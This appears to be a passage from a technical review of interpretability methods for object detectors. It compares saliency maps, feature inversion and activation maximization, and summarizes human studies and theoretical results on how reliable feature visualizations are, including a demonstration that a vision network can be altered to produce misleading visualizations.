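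A saliency map shows where the evidence for the car was in the image, while the inversion shows how the HOG features represented the water. The inverted patch may look like a car partly because of edges that the detector did not use, so the inversion doesn't show which edges led to the detection. A saliency map might highlight a band of ripples without showing that they resemble a bonnet and a windscreen once converted to HOG features.

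| | Saliency map | Feature inversion | Picture of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a photograph, a detector and one target detection | a feature vector | a network and one of its units, often with a large set of photographs |
| Output | a heat map over the photograph | a new image | a new image, or the photographs that activate the unit most |
| Scope | one prediction | one feature vector | one unit across all images |
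| Question | Which regions affected this result? | What do these features retain? | What does this unit respond to? |
| Typical error | highlights edges that the detector did not use, or leaves the cue unclear | adds details from the dictionary or image prior | hides the unit's weaker responses |

With a HOG detector, hiding part of an image also creates new edges, which HOG's rescaling can amplify. D-RISE's soft mask borders should reduce this effect but may not remove it. The concern is more general for neural networks, because their training data rarely includes photographs with blacked-out regions.

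*Det-LIME* (2026) applies saliency maps to a very similar problem, false detections of marine mammals. For correctly detected seals, the maps mostly highlighted the animal or its immediate edge. For false detections, they showed which regions had influenced the detector most. The paper cautions that a high value in the background means that changing that region changes the prediction, possibly because the detector combines it with features of the animal. Highlighted water in a map of a seal therefore does not prove that the detector mistook the water itself for a seal.

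### Where the line between them blurs

The distinction people sometimes draw between local saliency maps and global feature visualization applies to pictures of units but not to feature inversion. A saliency map is local because it explains one prediction, and a picture of a unit is global because it describes the whole model. The inverted sea-water patch is as specific to one photograph as any heat map, and it doesn't show how the detector represents other water.

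Researchers can also combine many saliency maps to support a claim about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped and resized the D-RISE maps for all detections of a class and averaged them. The average map for sinks had high values above the bounding box, which led them to realize that COCO's annotators had left the tap out of the box and that the detector had learned to use it anyway. For people, the upper body mattered most. In the detector trained with coloured dots, the average map for hydrants had a bright spot in the top left corner, so someone who didn't know about the dots could have discovered them from the map.

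Averaging can also hide differences between maps. The average map for giraffes shows whole animals facing left and right on top of each other. If a detector used a watermark in 2% of its photographs, the average would barely show it. Clustering the maps before averaging them can help. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a classifier and found that it relied on a watermark in some PASCAL photographs. When Petsiuk and colleagues clustered their own maps on COCO, they found nothing suspicious, only groups that were mirror images of each other.

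L-CRP, the method that traced frisbee detections to channels that respond to dogs, uses both approaches. It combines a heat map of one detection with example photographs from the whole dataset.

### Checking the claim about the two heads

Cao and Johnson synthesized images that suggested Mask R-CNN's class head relies more on texture and its box head more on structure. They then tested this on real photographs with three attribution methods that they adapted from classifiers: Grad-CAM; Mask, which looks for a small region sufficient to preserve the output; and NormGrad, which combines features and gradients. They made separate maps for the class score and for the horizontal and vertical corrections to the box.

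The maps were consistent with the claim, highlighting animal heads for the class, and edges and corners for the box. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the search or the image prior behind the synthesized images. But Cao and Johnson show only examples and give no measurements. They also cut off Grad-CAM's class maps at the edge of the proposed region, so these maps could not show any use of context outside it. And they fixed the Mask region at half the object's area, so that method would have highlighted only part of the object even if the class head had used all of it.

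Zhao and Chan provide some independent support. In their examples, ODAM's maps for the class score concentrated on the centre of the object, while those for the box coordinates covered the whole object. They used different detectors and a different method, so the difference between the heads is probably real. One could measure it by calculating the share of each map that lies within a few pixels of the object's outline, across all of COCO's validation photographs.

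The saliency maps support only the part of the claim about location. A bright spot on a sheep's head could mean that the classification head uses the texture of the wool, the shape of the ears, or both. The evidence for texture comes from the synthesized images and the style-transfer test.

### When one method is enough

For many practical questions, a saliency map is enough. It concerns the specific decision that went wrong, and users can check it by editing the photograph. If the map for a false hydrant detection highlights a coloured dot, they can erase the dot and run the detector again. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that methods like theirs are also more intuitive, because they directly measure the effect of hiding a region and need no rules for passing importance back through the network.

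Supporters of feature visualization can reply that a location often doesn't explain a detection. *PIEDet* (2026), which proposes a detector with built-in explanations, criticizes existing saliency methods for showing where a model attends but generally not which concept it finds there. A saliency map also covers only what is in the chosen photograph, so it can't produce objects nobody requested, such as the surfboards in Cao and Johnson's pictures of people. Someone who wants to know what a layer retains, for example to judge whether shared features would reveal faces, needs inversion, and a saliency map of one detection won't help.

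Fixing an error like the car in the water requires both a saliency map and a feature visualization. If the map highlights a band of ripples and the inverted features look like a windscreen in the same place, the features probably made the water resemble a car, and better features are a sensible remedy. If the map is instead brightest along the bottom of the patch, where the inversion shows only blur, the car-like shapes higher up had little to do with the detection. The next step would then be to look at what the template learned for those lower cells and at the photographs it was trained on.

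## Tests of whether feature visualizations can be trusted

Most tests of feature visualizations used image classifiers, often GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Findings about a classifier's channels should roughly hold for the channels of a detector's backbone, because backbones such as DETR's start out as ImageNet classifiers, and in R-CNN most of the gain from detection training came from the layers above the convolutional ones. The findings are a weaker guide to box heads, anchors and object queries, which classifiers don't have. The tests also concern activation maximization much more than feature inversion.

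### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If a picture of a unit is informative, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. In each trial, participants saw one photograph that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Reference images at the sides showed examples of both extremes, using either synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or other photographs.

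Participants were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthetic one and 73% for a photograph. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Photographs also led to higher accuracy than synthetic images for channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret.

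The comparison may favour photographs, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Suppose a channel responds to beaks, and its top photographs all show birds on branches. A participant could choose the photograph with a branch and be right without noticing the beak. Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images avoid this confusion, because the search doesn't favour adding a branch unless it raises the activation.

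Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim, again on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered. The study used 323 online workers, including 50 in each of five main conditions, and the two lead researchers also did the task.

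| Reference images | Online workers | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Even a rule that ignores the unit and keeps the most prominent object visible was right 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much workers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.14 with synthetic images and 0.33 with photographs, so people apparently interpreted the synthetic images less consistently.

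The square may be too crude to reveal an advantage for synthetic images. If it covers a bird's whole head, it doesn't help to know that the unit responds to the beak rather than the head. Accuracy was high for one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to chance for many others. Synthetic images gave no measurable advantage on this task, which is still a poor result for a method promoted for its ability to isolate causes.

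*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) replicated the simpler task on a much larger scale, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units across nine classifiers. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network on which it compared the two. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, synthetic images were clearly more useful than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Accuracy with photographs was around 80%, but dropped sharply when the two photographs to choose between had less extreme activations.

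These results probably hold for many detector backbones, since ResNet-50 is the standard backbone of DETR and of the four detectors that Cao and Johnson inverted. For naming a backbone channel, real photographs are a better place to start. The results have little bearing on layout inversion, which nobody uses to predict a channel's activation. They also measure something different from the HOG studies, in which people named the object in a reconstruction, since a picture can be easy to name and still be a poor guide to what the network will do.

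### A network built to produce false pictures

People might do badly on these tasks because the pictures are accurate but hard to read. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that the pictures can also be wrong. They altered GoogLeNet so that it handled synthetic images differently from photographs. This is possible because the usual search for a unit's preferred image starts from noise, and a network can easily distinguish the images at every step from photographs. A unit in the altered network could respond to feathers in photographs while the search returned a doughnut. The alterations could even make the search return the Mona Lisa.

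The alteration lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made the feature visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A regulator who relied on feature visualizations to audit a company's network could therefore miss something the company wanted to hide.

The general idea doesn't depend on classification, so it should also work on the class score of a detector's anchor. Layout inversion also starts from noise and may be just as vulnerable. However, the demonstration assumes that the auditor uses a visualization method known in advance. An auditor could switch to real photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those results too.

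One defence of feature visualization is that hardly anyone builds a network to deceive. An ordinary detector has no added part that separates synthetic images from photographs, so its visualizations may well be right. Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate deception may rarely be a realistic worry. They presented the altered network mainly as proof that a network's response to synthetic images can differ from its response to photographs, and then checked whether this happens in unaltered networks.

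### Whether ordinary networks treat synthetic images like photographs

For this check they used the unaltered GoogLeNet and made pictures for its output units, whose intended meaning is known because each stands for one class. If a picture for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. In each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations from the picture and those from photographs of the same class. They then put the result on a scale,

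$$s = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}},$$

where $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between two photographs of the same class and $r_{\text{different}}$ the correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a cat photograph and the "cat" picture 0.32. The score is then 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, so the picture resembles cat photographs barely more than an aeroplane does.

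The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

This weakens the defence considerably, because the network was ordinary. A network can evidently give a picture a high class score while processing it differently from photographs. But the conclusion seems too broad. Photographs of cats also have sofas and lawns in common, so a picture that isolated the cat perfectly would still score below 1. Shared backgrounds can't easily explain a score near zero in the middle layers, though, where many units respond to parts of objects. If the picture contained ears much like those in photographs, the units for ears should have responded. The experiment also tested only one visualization method on one old network, and methods with stronger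 priors might do better.

Detector researchers could run the same check with little effort. Cao and Johnson took their layouts from COCO photographs, so each of their pictures can be paired with a photograph that has the same objects in the same boxes. Researchers could compare the backbone's activations for the two, using photographs with other layouts to set the zero point of the score. A good score would be weaker evidence for a method such as DIODE, because its batch-normalization penalty already pushes the activations towards those of photographs.

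### A theorem about what the extremes reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualization could guarantee. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives every possible image a value between 0 and 1, and assume that the search returns the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values. This assumption is generous, because real searches only approximate these images. They then ask how well someone with this information can predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

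One can always guess the value halfway between the two extremes, and that guess is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The theorem shows that no better guarantee exists. For any rule a person uses to make predictions from the two images, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least this amount on some image. Another theorem shows that the person can't even be certain whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

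A small example shows why. Let $x_1$ measure how clearly an image contains a car's roof and $x_2$ how clearly it contains a wheel, both from 0 to 1. Consider two units,

$$f(x) = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2, \qquad f'(x) = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,x_2.$$

Both $f$ and $f'$ reach their maximum of 1 when the roof and the wheel are fully visible, and their minimum of 0 when neither is. A perfect visualization would therefore produce the same two pictures for both functions. But for a photograph with only a roof, $f$ is 0.99 and $f'$ is 0.01. Someone who had seen only the two pictures could do no better than guess 0.5 for either value.

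The theorems cover neural networks in general, including those trained to minimize their error on data. Knowing that $f$ always rises with its inputs doesn't help. A guarantee requires very strong knowledge of $f$, for example that it is constant or is a straight line in a single variable. Knowing that $f$ changes only slowly between similar images allows a rough prediction of whether its value is high or low, but nothing more exact.

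The same mathematics applies to a detector's class score, but the theorem is a worst-case result. The image on which the prediction fails may be a pattern no camera would record, and training might hardly ever produce the function that causes the failure. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualizations are usually misleading. It also assumes that the viewer sees only images with extreme activations. Photographs with medium activations would add information, and a picture of a lone roof would be enough to distinguish the two units in the example.

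Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. This is sensible advice for detectors, and much of the stronger evidence about how detectors work was already gathered this way. Cao and Johnson, for example, used synthesized pictures to form the hypothesis that detectors rely on texture for large objects, then tested it by repainting objects in photographs.

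### Clearer pictures, and where their content comes from

Developers of newer methods have mostly tried to make the pictures clearer, usually with a stronger image prior. Nguyen and colleagues, like Olah and colleagues, worry that the content may then come from the prior. They tested this on their own prior, a generator trained on ordinary photographs, by using it to visualize the units of a classifier trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The pictures had swapped colours, so the classifier influenced colour more strongly than the prior did. This result is more reassuring about colour than about details that the prior and the network would both tend to produce.

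Constraining the picture's frequencies strengthens the prior mildly. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Photographs have strong coarse waves and weak fine ones, while the noise that fools a network consists mostly of fine waves. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) presents MACO, a method that fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and searches only over the phases. MACO therefore needs no image generator, and little in its pictures can come from learned information about real objects.

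Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also searched over frequencies but did not fix the magnitudes. They applied the method to three convolutional classifiers and a Vision Transformer. For the small network MobileNet, the pictures often contained many copies of the same ladybird or butterfly, which they took as a sign that MobileNet relies on local features. They may be right, but they judged the pictures by eye, and the search itself may have caused the repetition, as with the scattered pieces of bell pepper.

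*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image in which each channel's activations are distributed as they are in reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. The photographs are either examples of the chosen class or those that activate the chosen unit most. For units inside the network, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird should count for little in the visualization of a unit that detects beaks.

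One test checked whether class pictures made with several methods were recognized by the classifier they came from and by CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. The figures below give the share of pictures each network assigned to the right class.

| Method | ResNet-50, own verdict | ResNet-50 pictures, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own verdict | ViT-L-16 pictures, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method of Olah and colleagues | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
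| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion (Yin and colleagues) | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The first two methods did badly even on the network whose output they maximize. Görgün and colleagues suggest that the pictures contain irrelevant features that raise the scores of other classes. ResNet-50 assigned every DeepInversion picture to the intended class, but CLIP did so less than a third of the time, so a network's own classifications are a poor test of the pictures generated from it.

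VITAL's pictures did about as well with CLIP as real photographs, and slightly better for the transformer. This is strong evidence that the pictures are recognizable, but weaker evidence that they show what the class score depends on, because the method started with photographs of that class. If a classifier recognized boats only by the water around them, its layers would still respond to hulls in the reference photographs, and VITAL might draw a hull. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but VITAL used them mainly for inner units. In a study of VITAL with 58 people, participants rated how well pictures matched a word or a set of example images, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in every part, but these tasks mostly measure clarity, and participants didn't have to predict the effect of covering a patch.

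Diffusion models supply the strongest priors so far. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every penalty amounts to a prior. Maximizing $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation, is the same as finding the most probable image when probabilities are proportional to $e^{s(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. A smoothness penalty is thus an assumption that smooth images are more likely. Their method, EnergyDPS, replaces this assumption with a diffusion model's distribution $p$ over natural images, and draws samples from

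$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the unit influences the picture.

The formula also makes the risk easy to calculate. For two images $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\; e^{\beta (s(A) - s(B))}.$$

Suppose a unit responds to birds and ignores branches, and the diffusion model gives a bird on a branch nine times the probability of the same bird against a plain sky. Both pictures activate the unit equally, so the exponential is 1. Nine pictures in ten will then show a branch, although it has no effect on the unit. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because $\beta$ multiplies the difference in activation, which is zero.

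Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features from DINOv3, an image encoder. The features were directions found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder rather than single units. The researchers tuned the methods they compared to reach similar activations, then asked four people to score the pictures for interpretability from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO averaged 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator activate the feature, averaged 1.95. Two language models used as extra raters also preferred EnergyDPS. But the raters' written descriptions of the features agreed only slightly more for EnergyDPS, with a spread of 0.25, compared with 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO.

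In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second guide to the diffusion process, a score for how well the picture matched a fixed text. As they strengthened it, the text score rose from about 4 to about 41 and the content of the pictures changed substantially, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They use this to argue against steering pictures with text, but a prior over natural images can also change the content with little effect on the activation. They acknowledge that the prior may favour plausible-looking images and miss unnatural patterns to which the model really responds.

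For detectors, a weak prior is therefore better whenever the question is about context, as it was with Cao and Johnson's surfboards. A road beneath a car in a diffusion model's picture would be very weak evidence about the detector, because the diffusion model draws roads beneath cars anyway. A strong prior is better for illustrating something that other evidence has already established.

### Units that respond to several things

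Even a picture free of artefacts can be misleading if the unit responds to more than one thing. Suppose that, in the GoogLeNet unit that responds to animal faces and car bodies, faces can raise the activation to 10 and cars to 9. A search that finds the maximum will return a picture of a face with no sign of a car. Borowski and colleagues mention the more general problem that a pattern that produces, for example, 70% of the maximum activation may never appear in such pictures.

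Repeating the search doesn't reliably solve this, because different random starts often lead to similar images, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Researchers have therefore tried to force variety. One way is to sort the photographs that activate a unit into groups and start each search from the average image of one group. Another is to penalize similar pictures, as HOGgles does. Maximizing two units together can also help, since "bird" with "apron" gives a different bird from "bird" with "candles". Nguyen and colleagues say these methods have had limited success. A similarity penalty, for instance, requires someone to decide how different two pictures should be, and too strong a penalty could produce differences unrelated to the unit.

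Real photographs have the same weakness, as with the top 16 regions for R-CNN's units, and a different collection may suggest a different name. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much the choice of photographs can matter. One measure of whether a name fits is the probability that a photograph with the named thing activates the unit more than a photograph without it. With $n$ photographs, of which a share $\rho$ contain the thing, the measured value lies within

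$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03 if half of them contain the thing, and 0.43 if one in a thousand does. Since a useless name scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1, the second margin guarantees almost nothing. The margins also apply to a single name fixed in advance, and become wider when a program chooses the best of many names.

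Yan and colleagues therefore propose redrawing the collection at random many times, naming the unit each time, and reporting every name that comes up. This would suit detector channels well. The YOLOv6 channel for wavy texture that responds to blankets, feathers and water might get a different name from each draw, which would be a useful warning. A detector's outputs have the same problem. The "car" score of an anchor should respond to cars seen from the front and from the side, but one synthesized picture may show only one view.

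### Checks for a detector study

A second detector run on the pictures, as in Cao and Johnson's test, should have a different backbone and different training photographs from the first, since two detectors that share both may also share their oddities. This check is much less useful when the prior is strong, because any detector will probably classify a diffusion model's car as a car, whichever detector guided the search.

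Varying the random starts is useful, even though it may miss some of a unit's meanings. An unrequested object that appears in one picture out of fifty may be an accident of the initial noise, but one that appears in thirty needs an explanation. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper shows only the best picture, so researchers should report how often each object appeared.

One can test what the prior contributes by repeating the search on a copy of the detector with randomized weights, as others have done for saliency maps. With a smoothness prior, the result should be shapeless. If wheels still appear, they can't come from anything the detector learned. The test is harder to interpret for feature inversion, because random filters may preserve most of a photograph, and an inverse network trained on their output could then reconstruct it well. That reconstruction would be correct,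 since the features would contain the image.

The most direct test of a visualization is to alter a real photograph, because this shows how the detector behaves on a nearly natural image. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird. This confirmed that a branch alone could be enough to produce such a caption, as the synthesized images had suggested.

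Suppose a synthesized picture suggests that a detector recognizes cars by their roofline. A researcher could test this by covering the roof in several hundred photographs of cars, since a single photograph is only an illustration, and measuring how far the "car" score falls. Because editing can itself disturb a detector, the researcher would also cover an equally large part of the door in copies of the same photographs and compare the two drops. If the drops are equal, the picture has provided no useful information about the roof.
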